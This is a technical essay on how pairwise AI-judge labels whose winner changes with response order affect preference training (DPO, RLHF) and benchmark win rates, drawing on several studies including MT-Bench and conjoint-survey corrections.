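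Political scientists have a check much like the two-order test. In a conjoint survey, people choose between two profiles, such as two election candidates, whose features the researcher assigns at random. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) reran eight published studies with new respondents. They repeated each respondent's first pair at the end of the set, with the left and right profiles swapped. People picked the same profile 77% of the time on average, with a range of 73% to 81% across the eight studies. None of the 9,472 respondents across all the team's surveys reported noticing the repetition.

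Clayton and colleagues keep every answer and correct the estimate afterwards. They assume that each person has a fixed preference between two profiles and reports the opposite with probability τ. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ².

At 75% agreement, τ is about 0.15. If a share ρ of people truly prefer an option, the share who choose it is ρ(1 − τ) + (1 − ρ)τ. Solving for ρ gives

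ρ = (observed share − τ) / (1 − 2τ).

With τ at 0.15, an observed share of 60% becomes 64%.

A single value of τ is enough because people's reliability hardly depended on which profiles they saw. Clayton and colleagues measured agreement for 48 pairings of news articles in two separate samples. The rates for the same pairing correlated at 0.23 between the samples, which is compatible with chance. When they grouped the answers by type of respondent, the correlation was 0.85. Younger, non-white and male respondents were often less reliable. Deleting the inconsistent answers would therefore change the mix of people while leaving the mix of questions roughly the same.

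Unlike people's flips, AI judges' flips depend strongly on the pair. By the formula above, GPT-5.4-mini's τ on CLEAR would be 0.22 for the closest quarter of pairs and 0.02 for the widest quarter. A single overall value of about 0.11 would correct the close pairs too little and the wide ones too much. The formula also assumes that the two errors are independent, which is wrong for a judge whose flips nearly all favor the first position. For people, position seems to matter little. In three more surveys, Clayton and colleagues compared repeats with and without the swap and found that the difference was too small to affect their corrections meaningfully.

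Their method also depends on why people change their answers. In the paper's supplement, Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that researchers shouldn't use the correction if people choose as random utility theory describes and make no reporting errors, because the variation is then part of their preferences and there is no error to correct. They think this is unlikely in conjoint surveys but possible in some settings.

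A developer with an AI judge faces the same question about the worked model, where the preference for X was 73% but X won 88% of the labels kept after filtering. If the judge definitely prefers X and sometimes makes mistakes, filtering improves the labels. If 73% correctly measures how strongly the judge prefers X, the kept labels exaggerate that preference.

### Dropping raters instead of pairs

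Another remedy is to remove inconsistent raters. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examine this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on human judgements of its output. They used two datasets of human scores from 0 to 100, and counted a rater as inconsistent on two very similar items if the scores differed by at least 15 points. One rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

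In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half of the raters scored them about 13 points higher than the other half. Filtering out the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Selecting for consistency therefore shifted the labels towards harm instead of only reducing noise. Some of this shift may come from the scale, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent by 15 points.

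Dropping a rater removes all of that person's answers, including the consistent ones, which changes whose views count, but the prompts stay as long as someone else rated them. Dropping flipped pairs from a single AI judge keeps the judge but removes some of the comparisons. The 18.6% therefore doesn't show how many labels a consistency filter would change, and the filter never reverses a label anyway. With a panel of judges, dropping flipped pairs both removes comparisons and shifts influence between judges, as when Qwen gained influence over the panel in *Who Judges Matters*.

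Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistent answers shouldn't all be treated the same way. They classified 44 cases in which a rater had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. In 25 cases they concluded that the rater had no real preference, often because the content gave no basis for one, and they would exclude or down-weight such answers. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed a preference on the spot from whichever considerations came to mind, as with an AI's neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model. They see some value in these answers, because someone who picks one response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and they think it can be reasonable to train on it. But they think a model shouldn't learn variation that follows the order of presentation.

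A consistency filter discards every flipped pair. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether dropping or down-weighting inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

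## What filtering does to models trained on the labels

A consistency filter can make labels more accurate and still produce a worse model, because the model can't learn from the discarded pairs. Finding out which effect is larger requires training models on both the filtered and unfiltered versions of a dataset. One experiment did nearly that with rankings of seven responses. Other experiments removed pairs that were close or hard to learn, which overlap only partly with the pairs whose labels flip when the response order is swapped.

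### Training on consistent rankings

Devine (2024), in *Are You Sure?*, collected answers from seven language models to 2,714 prompts in 62 languages. For each prompt, GPT-4 ranked all seven answers in a single call, and did this five times at temperature zero. Each time, the script reshuffled both the answers and the order in which GPT-4 had to explain its view of them. The rankings were unstable, with only 8.4% of the top answers coming first all five times and 20.2% of the bottom answers coming last all five times.

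Devine measured the agreement between a prompt's five rankings with Kendall's W, which adds up each answer's ranks and compares the spread of the totals with the largest spread possible. Five identical rankings give a W of 1, and five random ones average 0.2. For each prompt, Devine used the answer with the best total as the preferred response and the one with the worst total as the rejected response. Devine then trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model on these pairs with ORPO, a method related to DPO that needs no reference copy of the model.

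The table gives each model's average MT-Bench score in six languages. GPT-4-Turbo awarded the scores, out of 10.

| Training set | Prompts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 0 | 7.42 |
| All prompts | 2,714 | 7.71 |
| Most consistent 75% | 2,018 | 7.78 |
| Most consistent 50% | 1,350 | 7.91 |
| Most consistent 25% | 674 | 7.84 |
| A random half | about 1,350 | 7.47 |

Keeping a random half of the data, as a control, lowered the score by 0.24, while keeping the consistent half raised it by 0.20. The consistent half also gave a higher score than the random half in every language, so the choice of prompts seems to have mattered.

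The consistent half's advantage over the full dataset is less certain. According to the paper's text, training on the consistent half gave better results in five of the six languages, but its table shows four gains, a tie in English and a small loss in French. Russian and German account for 86% of the total gain, and the Russian score excludes mathematics, coding and reasoning.

Results on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, are another reason for caution. The starting model averaged 66.4% over 12 languages. Training on all the prompts reduced that to 53.5%, while training on the most consistent 75%, 50% and 25% gave 66.2%, 60.2% and 66.9%. If consistency explained these scores, the 50% set should have scored between the other two. Its much lower score suggests that results can differ by several points from one training run to the next, which would make a difference of 0.20 on MT-Bench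 hard to interpret.

GPT-4 supplied both the training labels and the MT-Bench scores. Selecting prompts whose responses GPT-4 judges consistently could teach a model to match GPT-4's preferences without making it better for people, a risk Devine acknowledges.

Devine's filter reshuffles the answers five times rather than testing each pair in both orders, so it mixes the order effect with rerun noise and any effect of the explanation order. Five shuffles also don't balance seven positions. A given answer has a 46% chance of never appearing first, and for about one pair in 16, the same answer comes earlier all five times. Because W describes the whole ranking, the filter can discard a prompt whose best and worst answers never change if the order of the other five varies. Devine suggests that comparing only the top and bottom answers might work better. The filter also keeps a fixed share of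 prompts, so it would have kept half of them even if GPT-4 had ranked at random.

This experiment is still the most relevant here, because every model in the table learned from the same pool of rankings, which took 13,570 successful calls. All arms averaged the rankings; one kept every prompt, and the others then filtered them. For the same amount of judging, the result mildly favours filtering. But any inconsistent prompt that was kept counted as much in training as a consistent one. Soft labels like those in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* would have reduced its influence without removing it.

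### Examples that are hard to learn

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, report much larger gains from a filter that doesn't use the judge. They split a dataset in half, train a model with DPO on each half, and calculate the DPO loss, −log σ(m), for each pair in the half that model wasn't trained on. A high loss means that training on the other pairs shifted the model toward the response this pair's label rejects. Three random splits give six models and three losses per pair, and the filter removes the pairs with the highest average loss.

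This loss is an easily computed substitute for a more direct measure of difficulty, the training step after which a model reliably separates the preferred response from the rejected one. Gao and colleagues found that different training runs learn pairs in much the same order. When averaged over runs, the loss and the training step had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 across four models.

Gao and colleagues kept the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 AI-labelled pairs, and trained on it from easy to hard. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares answers to 805 questions with GPT-4-Turbo's. The win rate was 28.9% for Mistral-7B, compared with 12.5% for ordinary DPO, and 25.3% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 15.5%. They took the figures for ordinary DPO from another paper, so differences in training could explain part of the gap.

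Their own comparison avoids that problem. They used a reward model to pick the winners and ran three versions of DPO on four models and two datasets, with three random seeds each. Training on only the easy pairs worked better than training on all of them. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard ones.

Gao and colleagues argue that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. On the smaller Argilla-7k dataset, the best share of pairs to train on rose with model size, from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. If that pattern is general, no single share is best for every model. But a consistency filter would give all three models the same pairs, because it depends only on the judge.

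They also reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs to test whether wrong labels explained the drop in performance. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they conclude that label noise isn't the main cause. But this test can't rule out the kind of noise that matters here. Reversing labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong, and labels that are right about half the time, like single verdicts on flipped pairs, stay about half right after a reversal.

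Difficulty in this sense is a poor proxy for flipping. Gao and colleagues sorted the pairs into easy, medium and difficult groups and found that the gaps between GPT-4's ratings overlapped heavily across the three. Many difficult pairs are therefore not close calls for the judge. One of the hardest pairs came from a request to punctuate a line about a ferry trip. The dataset's preferred response added a long travel essay, while the rejected one just punctuated the line. A judge that favors longer responses could choose the essay in both orders. A consistency filter would then keep that label, but a filter based on training loss can catch it.

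The filter hurts performance in mathematics, where examples tend to be hard. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after training on the easiest half. Some of the lost points were for correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping the easiest 60% instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The other three models scored 0.8 to 6.1 points lower on GSM8K with the filter than with ordinary DPO. A consistency filter could similarly lower scores in a subject if it removes many of that subject's examples.

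### Close pairs under a different loss

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion that such pairs should be discarded. They define a difficult pair by the gap between the scores that a language model gave the two responses. This measure is closer to the preference gap Δ than Gao and colleagues' measure, and close pairs flip more often. But in the last section's study of school texts and essays, most of the judges were still consistent on the majority of the closest pairs, so removing close pairs and removing flipped pairs would produce quite different datasets.

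They think the problem lies in how DPO treats such pairs. Its loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so training can lower the probability of both. Suppose both responses start with a log-probability of −50, and training moves the preferred one to −60 and the rejected one to −65. The loss improves because the preferred response now leads by 5, even though the model has become less likely to write it. Pang and colleagues say this often happens when the two responses are similar.

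MixDPO uses DPO on the pairs with wide score gaps, working from easy to hard. For pairs with a gap below 0.5, it switches to supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the preferred response and ignores the rejected one. On UltraFeedback, 7,387 pairs (about 12%) fell below that threshold.

With Llama-3-8B, MixDPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 16.8% under ordinary DPO to 36.7%. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for a judge's preference for longer answers, rose from 9.4% to 14.4%. On Arena-Hard, the same model did worse than ordinary DPO, at 16.6% compared with 20.4%, although Pang and colleagues describe the gains as consistent. With Mistral-7B, the gains on AlpacaEval 2 were about 2 to 2.5 points, and the Arena-Hard win rate hardly changed.

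In a more relevant comparison, three versions of the Llama model first went through the same DPO training on the easy pairs. One then continued with DPO on the close pairs, another stopped, and the third switched to supervised fine-tuning. Pang and colleagues report that switching to supervised fine-tuning gave a clearly better length-controlled win rate than stopping. They claim only that switching did no substantial damage to the ordinary win rate.

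The result depends heavily on how many pairs get this treatment. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowered the ordinary win rate from 36.7% to 25.5%. At 1.5, with about half the dataset in the fine-tuning stage, the win rate fell to 2.6%, below the starting model's 10.2%.

For close pairs, MixDPO fine-tunes on the text of one response and discards the comparison, so its result is evidence that close pairs often contain a response worth imitating. To do the same with a flipped pair, the developer would first have to decide which response to imitate, though the choice may not matter much if both are good.

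### Whether the gains carry over

Pang and colleagues also reran Gao and colleagues' filter, which gives some idea of how far its benefits extend to other models and datasets. The table shows each paper's AlpacaEval 2 results for DPO on all the pairs, then for DPO with the filter.

| Source | Model | Dataset | Win rate: all / filtered | Length-controlled: all / filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 12.5% / 28.9% | 15.1% / 27.1% |
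| Gao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | UltraFeedback | 15.5% / 25.3% | 18.2% / 24.9% |
| Pang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 4.7% / 5.5% | 5.1% / 3.9% |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | UltraFeedback | 16.8% / 30.4% | 9.4% / 8.9% |
| Pang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | UltraFeedback | 3.6% / 5.6% | 2.4% / 3.1% |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Argilla-7k | 12.2% / 5.2% | 2.9% / 3.6% |
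| Pang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Pairs from another project | 20.3% / 1.1% | 19.5% / 3.3% |

Win rates aren't comparable between the two papers because Pang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge, so the direction of change within each row is more informative. With the filter, the ordinary win rate rose in all five UltraFeedback rows, but the length-controlled rate rose in only three. For Llama-3-8B in Pang and colleagues' rerun, the ordinary rate nearly doubled while the length-controlled rate fell slightly, so longer answers may explain much of that gain. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses.

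Outside UltraFeedback, the ordinary win rate fell in both cases. The drop to 1.1% looks more like a failed training run than a fair measure of the filter. Pang and colleagues were also testing a competing method, although they say they tuned the baselines as well as they could. Even without that result, a gain on one model and dataset is weak evidence for a gain on another. There is no obvious reason to expect consistency filters to generalize better, given how much the order effect varies between tasks.

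### Recording a tie

A developer can also keep a close pair in DPO by labeling it a tie. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) first tested what happens when tied pairs go into ordinary DPO with one response labeled the winner.

For two translation tasks, a language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic quality measure, scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, and the one with the slightly higher score counted as the winner. For a summarisation task, Chen and colleagues trained a model with DPO on all the data, then used it to find the closest pair for each prompt. This gave about 14,000 tied pairs, or 15% of the total.

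On all three tasks, the best model came from clear pairs alone. Adding the tied pairs lowered performance, although it also kept the trained model closer to its starting point. Chen and colleagues explain the second effect with a formula for the ideal result of DPO training. Let γ be the probability that X is preferred to Y. Then

log(odds of X over Y after training) = log(odds before training) + (1/β) × log(γ / (1 − γ)),

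where the odds compare how likely the model is to write X and Y, and β is the DPO setting that holds the model near its starting point. (It has nothing to do with the order effect b.) For a true tie, γ is one half, the last term is zero and the model should keep its original odds.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the Bradley–Terry formula inside DPO with formulas that allow ties. In one of these, the 1967 Rao–Kupper formula, X wins with probability σ(m − α), loses with probability σ(−m − α), and otherwise ties. As before, m is the model's margin in favour of X, and α is the margin below which a judge tends to see no difference. They set α to about 1.1, so that two equal responses tie half the time. At a margin of 2, X wins 71% of the time, ties 25% and loses 4%.

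Apart from a constant, the loss for a tie is −log σ(m − α) − log σ(−m − α). With α = 0, it is the loss from storing both contradictory labels for a flipped pair, and it likewise pulls the margin towards zero. A positive α also makes clear pairs push the model harder, raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.75 at a margin of zero, which may help offset the pull of the ties.

The new versions could train on the tied pairs without the loss in performance. They produced translations and summaries as good as those from ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs, though no better, and stayed closer to the starting model.

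Training on tied pairs did make the models better at recognising ties. On new translation pairs, with β at 0.1, the model trained only on clear pairs identified 87% of clear pairs and 33% of tied ones. The Rao–Kupper version, trained on both, identified 75% and 72%. Chen and colleagues also found that models trained only on clear pairs nearly always gave tied pairs a preference probability close to 0 or 1. Any filter that removes close pairs could plausibly have this side effect, and a benchmark that measures only answer quality wouldn't reveal it.

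Their ties come from small differences in score, not from changes of winner, so the method suits some flipped pairs better than others. A tie is a fair label if a pair flips because the judge has almost no preference, but not for the earlier pair with Δ = 1 and b = 2. The judge clearly prefers X there, but most two-order tests would still produce a flip, and labeling those flips as ties would teach the model that the responses are equal.

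### Removing verdicts that form cycles

When a prompt has several responses, a developer can look for contradictions between pairs as well as within them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues do this during reinforcement learning in *Voting with the Graph* (2025). The model in training writes several responses to a prompt, the judge compares every pair, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. A response's reward is usually its win rate.

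Suppose five responses have the true order A, B, C, D, E, and the judge gets every pair right except that it picks E over B. B and C then have two wins each, and D and E have one each, so win rates can't separate B from C or D from E. The wrong verdict also creates a cycle in which B beats C, C beats E and E beats B. If the developer drops that verdict, the other nine all agree with the true order. Liu and colleagues' method, Topological Consensus Rewards, searches for an order that contradicts few verdicts, deletes those verdicts and rewards each response with its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

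The method deletes verdicts and keeps every response in training. A consistency filter would have the same advantage here, since a response whose comparison with one rival flipped would usually still have stable comparisons with others. Discarding therefore loses much less training data than it would in a dataset of separate pairs, where it removes both responses.

With four responses per prompt, cycles appeared in 5.0% of GPT-5.2's cases and 8.2% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 prompts, with five runs per method, and tested it on Arena-Hard:

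| Treatment of conflicting verdicts | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Keep them all and use the win rate | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Reverse the conflicting verdicts | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| HodgeRank, which fits scores by least squares | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Topological Consensus Rewards | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

The gain over the win rate is 1.3 points, about twice its standard error. The method was ahead with all four judging prompts, by 0.8 to 1.7 points, so a small benefit is likely. HodgeRank, which keeps every verdict and fits scores to them, came within 0.4 points of the method. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using all the comparisons together than for deleting any of them.

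Deletion can even produce a ranking that the labels don't support. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with no other responses, all three have the same win rate. The algorithm still removes one verdict and ranks the responses, and which one comes first depends on how the code breaks ties.

Checking for cycles doesn't replace a two-order test. Suppose a judge always picks the response shown first, and responses A, B and C are equally good. If the script always shows A before B and C, and B before C, the verdicts form a consistent ranking with no cycle. If the order is random for each pair, a cycle appears a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues use the method to target random errors and accept that it doesn't remove stable biases.

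A judge with fewer cycles does not necessarily give better verdicts either. Among the four judging prompts, the one with the fewest cycles (2.3% of cases) was the least accurate, at 76.8%, and the one with the most (6.7%) was the most accurate, at 85.7%. Liu and colleagues explain that a cautious prompt produces more ties, which leave fewer verdicts to form a cycle. Ties could likewise raise retention rates that count stable ties as consistent, without making the verdicts more accurate.

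### Separating the effects of a filter

None of these experiments compares two-order filtering with averaging and random order using the same number of judge calls. They do show that a filter changes several properties of a dataset at once, which would make a simple before-and-after comparison hard to interpret.

The number of pairs is the easiest factor to control. Devine's random half suggests that losing half the data lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.24 points, and that using the consistent half instead of a random half raised it by 0.44. Without that control, the comparison would have shown only the net gain of 0.20. The 0.44 still combines the effects of more reliable labels and easier comparisons.

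Chen and colleagues' translation experiments help separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of close pairs. BLEURT both picked the winner of each tied pair and scored the finished models, so the labels were correct by the metric used for evaluation, yet adding the tied pairs still lowered performance. A filter that removes close pairs could therefore help DPO even if every label it removed was correct. If so, the benefit might come from the remaining pairs being easier, and a developer could get it more cheaply by choosing responses that differ more before labeling them.

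Filtering also makes the labels more one-sided. In the worked model, it doubles their log-odds. The formula for ideal DPO training divides the log-odds by β, so doubling them has the same effect as halving β. Suppose the judge prefers X at odds of 2.7 to 1 and β is 0.5. Ideal training on the unfiltered labels would multiply the model's odds of writing X over Y by 7.4. Training on the filtered labels would multiply them by 55, the same as using unfiltered labels with β at 0.25. A developer who compares the two datasets at the same β is therefore, in effect, restraining the model less on the filtered one, and either dataset could produce the better model for that reason alone. Tuning β separately for each dataset would mostly remove the problem.

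Real training doesn't reach this ideal, especially with one label per pair. But softening the kept labels helped in the music study, which fits the pattern because softening partly undoes the exaggeration.

The value of a flipped pair also depends on which model the developer is training. A chat model can learn at most a little from the pair about which response is better. For a judge being trained to ignore order, the pair is an example of the mistake to correct, and a training set of only consistent pairs would contain no such examples. The developer would still need the correct winner from another source, such as human labels, because rewarding the judge only for giving the same answer in both orders could teach it to pick the longer response every time.

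## What each rule does to win rates and rankings

When a developer uses labels to rank finished systems instead of training new ones, the rule for flipped pairs directly changes the published result. With the same judge and responses, a system's win rate can be 55%, 60% or 70%, depending on the rule.

### One hundred pairs under each rule

Suppose a judge compares systems A and B on 100 prompts, in both orders and without ties. A wins in both orders on 30 prompts, B wins in both on 20, and the winner changes with the order on the other 50. On 40 of those 50, the judge picks the first response both times, and on the other 10 it picks the second both times.

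| Rule | Judge calls | A's win rate | Question the figure answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the flips | 200 | 60% | When the judge picks the same winner in both orders, how often is it A? |
| Count each flip as half a win | 200 | 55% | How often does A win if each system comes first half the time? |
| One random order per pair | 100 | 55% on average | The same question, with a less precise answer |
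| Always show A first | 100 | 70% | How often does A win from the first position? |

The 60% is 30 wins out of the 50 remaining pairs. It covers only the prompts on which the judge picks the same response when the order is swapped, and it does not measure how rare those prompts are.

The 55% covers all 100 prompts, but it counts each flip as half a win for each response. The judge may lean towards A on most of the flipped pairs, or towards B. If it has an underlying preference on every flipped pair, the share of all pairs on which it prefers A could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

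If the judge sees each pair once, in a random order, A has a 50% chance of winning each pair whose verdict depends on the order. A's win rate will usually fall between 48% and 62%, even if the judge always repeats its verdict when rerun in the same order.

If A always comes first, it wins 70 pairs, made up of its 30 consistent pairs and the 40 flips that favour the first position. If B always comes first, A's win rate is only 40%, so neither result is a fair comparison of the two systems.

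The first two rules use the same evidence. If r is the retention rate and w is A's share of the consistent pairs, then

win rate with flips as half wins = ½ + r(w − ½).

Counting flips as half wins therefore shrinks A's lead over 50% in proportion to the retention rate, but never changes which of two systems is ahead. In this example, the 60% from discarding flips is no better evidence that A is ahead than the 55% from counting them as half wins. A's lead is about 1.4 standard errors under both rules, because discarding half the pairs doubles the lead and roughly doubles the standard error.

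The size of the lead matters on a leaderboard. On the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, a 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 35 points, 60% to about 70, and 70% to about 147.

With more than two systems, the choice of rule can also change their ranking. Suppose system C also plays B on 100 prompts. C wins 52 pairs in both orders, B wins 38, and 10 flip. Discarding the flips gives C 57.8%, which puts it behind A. Counting them as half wins gives C 57%, which puts it ahead. Discarding favors A because A does well on the half of its prompts where the judge is consistent, and the other half, which have no stable winner, are ignored.

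### MT-Bench's tie rule

The half-win rule dates from early work on AI judges. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Their judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, and an answer won only if the judge preferred it both times. If the judge's preference changed with the order, they called the pair a tie. They also described random order as a more aggressive alternative that can work well at a large scale.

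Counting flipped verdicts as ties keeps every question in the benchmark. This matters because consistency varied a lot by subject. In one test, verdicts were consistent on 86% of mathematics and coding pairs, 42% of writing pairs and 36% of humanities pairs. If each of the eight subjects starts with the same number of pairs, discarding the inconsistent ones would raise the combined share of mathematics and coding from 25% to 33% and lower that of writing and humanities from 25% to 15%. A system that is good at mathematics would benefit even though its answers had not improved.

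Zheng and colleagues also measured how often AI judges agreed with people on MT-Bench and on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. They calculated agreement in two ways. The first included ties and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties, while the second used only votes where both the AI judge and the person picked a winner. The MT-Bench figures in the table are for the first part of each question.

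| Comparison | Ties and flips included | Ties and flips excluded |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench: GPT-4 and experts | 66% (1,343 votes) | 85% (859 votes) |
| MT-Bench: two experts | 63% (721 votes) | 81% (479 votes) |
| Arena: GPT-4 and users | 64% (3,066 votes) | 87% (1,944 votes) |
| Arena: GPT-3.5 and users | 54% (3,061 votes) | 83% (1,567 votes) |
| Arena: Claude and users | 53% (3,062 votes) | 84% (1,475 votes) |

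The paper's well-known claim of over 80% agreement comes from the right-hand column. If every vote counts equally, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on about 886 of the 1,343 MT-Bench votes, and on about 730 of the 859 that remained after the exclusion. The 484 excluded votes, 36% of the total, therefore contained only about 156 agreements and about 72% of all the disagreements.

Part of the rise comes from the scoring, because random guessing would agree 33% of the time with three possible verdicts and 50% with two. But with the correction for chance used in Cohen's kappa, agreement still rises from 0.49 to 0.70. The excluded votes are harder on average. Even among votes with a winner on both sides, agreement was about 70% for closely matched models and nearly 100% for the most unequal ones.

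Pairs were excluded in three cases: the expert called a tie, GPT-4 called a tie, or GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. The published totals don't separate these cases, so we can't tell from them how much of the rise comes from changed verdicts alone.

Under both rules, GPT-4 agreed with human experts slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. GPT-4 leads the other two AI judges by 10 or 11 points when ties and flips count, but by only 3 or 4 when they are discarded, because discarding them removes more of the weaker judges' votes.

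Excluded pairs aren't always close calls. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested four AI judges on the relevance of search passages. With ties excluded, every judge was over 85% accurate, and the best reached 93%. But these figures leave out the nearly one-third of cases in which the judges treated unacceptable passages as equal to the best ones, which is a serious failure for a search engine. Averaging the probabilities from both orders wouldn't have helped much, because on about 75% of the tied pairs the judge chose opposite passages in the two orders with over 95% confidence each time.

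### Consistency and rankings with current judges

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, applied the same tie rule to five newer judges. The judges compared nine systems on 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles in which the user had picked a winner. Han and Kim then fitted Bradley–Terry rankings, counting each tie as half a win, and compared them with the ranking from the users' votes. The last column, derived from the paper's rank correlations, shows how many of the 36 system pairs each judge's ranking put in the opposite order to the users' ranking.

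| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Ties under the rule | System pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 11.6% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 13.3% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 14.9% | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 17.5% | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 22.1% | 15 |

The most consistent judge didn't give the ranking closest to the users'. With only nine systems and five judges, the order within the table isn't reliable, and agreeing with Arena users doesn't make a ranking right. Brocai and Becker found that flips on close pairs do little harm to a ranking, and these results fit that, since Haiku's verdict changed on 17% of battles and its ranking was still close to the users'.

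Almost none of the ties in the table are cases where the judge called a tie twice. Opus has a tie rate of 11.6%, but its verdict changed between the two orders on 10.6% of battles, so it called a tie twice on only about 1%. The other four judges did so on less than 1%. A paper that reported only Opus's tie rate would give the impression that Opus often found two responses equally good, when most of those ties came from changed verdicts.

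Discarding ties instead of counting them as half wins would usually change these judges' win rates less than in the 100-pair example. If ties were spread evenly across systems, a 60% win rate with ties discarded would become 58.8% for Opus and 57.8% for Luna with ties counted as half wins. Han and Kim don't report a ranking without the ties, so their results don't show whether discarding them would change the order of the nine systems.

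### What a second order gained in practice

Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, measured the gain on student essays. Five language models compared 5,000 pairs of essays, and a small neural network turned the verdicts into a score for each essay. One version used a single verdict per pair, while the other used both orders and recorded 0.5 if the verdicts conflicted or either was a tie. The figures in the table are quadratic weighted kappas, which penalise large disagreements with the human graders most. ASAP contains school essays, and TOEFL11 contains essays from an English test for non-native speakers.

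| Judge | ASAP: verdicts changed | ASAP: one order / both | TOEFL11: verdicts changed | TOEFL11: one order / both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% | 0.611 / 0.617 | 51.4% | 0.510 / 0.536 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.8% | 0.630 / 0.635 | 39.0% | 0.588 / 0.608 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6% | 0.661 / 0.670 | 23.8% | 0.628 / 0.633 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.8% | 0.633 / 0.630 | 10.5% | 0.664 / 0.658 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 0.649 / 0.653 | 17.0% | 0.648 / 0.645 |

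Agreement rose in seven cases and fell in three, with an average gain of about 0.006. Only two gains exceeded 0.01. Both were on TOEFL11, for judges that changed at least 39% of their verdicts on that dataset. The three losses are small enough to be noise.

The gains were small partly because the single-order version was already fairly well balanced. Shibata and Miyamura sampled ordered pairs at random, so each essay was about as likely to come first as second. Each essay also appeared in many pairs, so random errors could average out. Their experiment compares random order with using both orders, so it doesn't show how much damage a fixed order would do.

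The version with both orders also used twice as many judge calls. In a separate test with GPT-4o, more pairs led to more accurate scores, so judging 5,000 new pairs instead might have produced some or all of the gain.

*Joint Consistency* (Yao, Gastpar and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly small effect in mathematics. Its method chooses among many models' answers to a competition problem, using a judge's score for each solution and the judge's comparisons between solutions. Across four competitions and three sample sizes, the method chose the correct answer an average of 97.1% of the time when the judge compared solutions in both orders and 96.8% when it used one order, a difference of 0.22 points before rounding.

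The difference between the two single orders is larger than that average suggests. The paper's results imply about 96.1% for one order and 97.6% for the other, so one single order did better than using both. A developer wouldn't know in advance which order that was, and using both avoids having to guess. The differences are also small compared with the variation between repeated runs, which was often 2 or 3 points.

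The method also used individual solution scores. Without them, its accuracy with both orders was only 84.7%, so the scores may have compensated for many bad comparisons. The result is therefore weak evidence about benchmarks that rely on comparisons alone.

### When the second order is worth its cost

For a win rate, the choice between a second call on the same pair and a first call on a new one comes down to how often pairs flip. Let p be A's win rate with flips counted as half wins, and f the share of pairs that flip. Assuming no ties, the average of two random-order verdicts on separate pairs has variance p(1 − p)/2. The average of two verdicts on one pair, one in each order, has variance p(1 − p) − f/4. The second order is therefore the better use of a call when

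f > 2p(1 − p).

For evenly matched systems, this means more than half the pairs must flip. The 100-pair example is almost exactly at the break-even point, with a flip rate of 50% against a threshold of 49.5%. Judging 200 different pairs once each, in random order, would have given nearly the same standard error of 3.5 points.

Most current judges are well below that threshold. Han and Kim's judges changed 11% to 22% of their verdicts. Even on the near-identical responses that Ai and colleagues used, judges changed an average of 28.9% of verdicts for advertisements with a sponsorship notice and 33.9% for those without. If new pairs are available and cost little, a developer who only wants a precise win rate should usually judge more pairs, with the responses in random order.

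New pairs often aren't available. Once the judge has seen every prompt in a fixed benchmark such as Arena-Hard, judging each pair again in the reverse order is one of the few ways left to reduce the error. Generating two new responses can also cost far more than another judge call.

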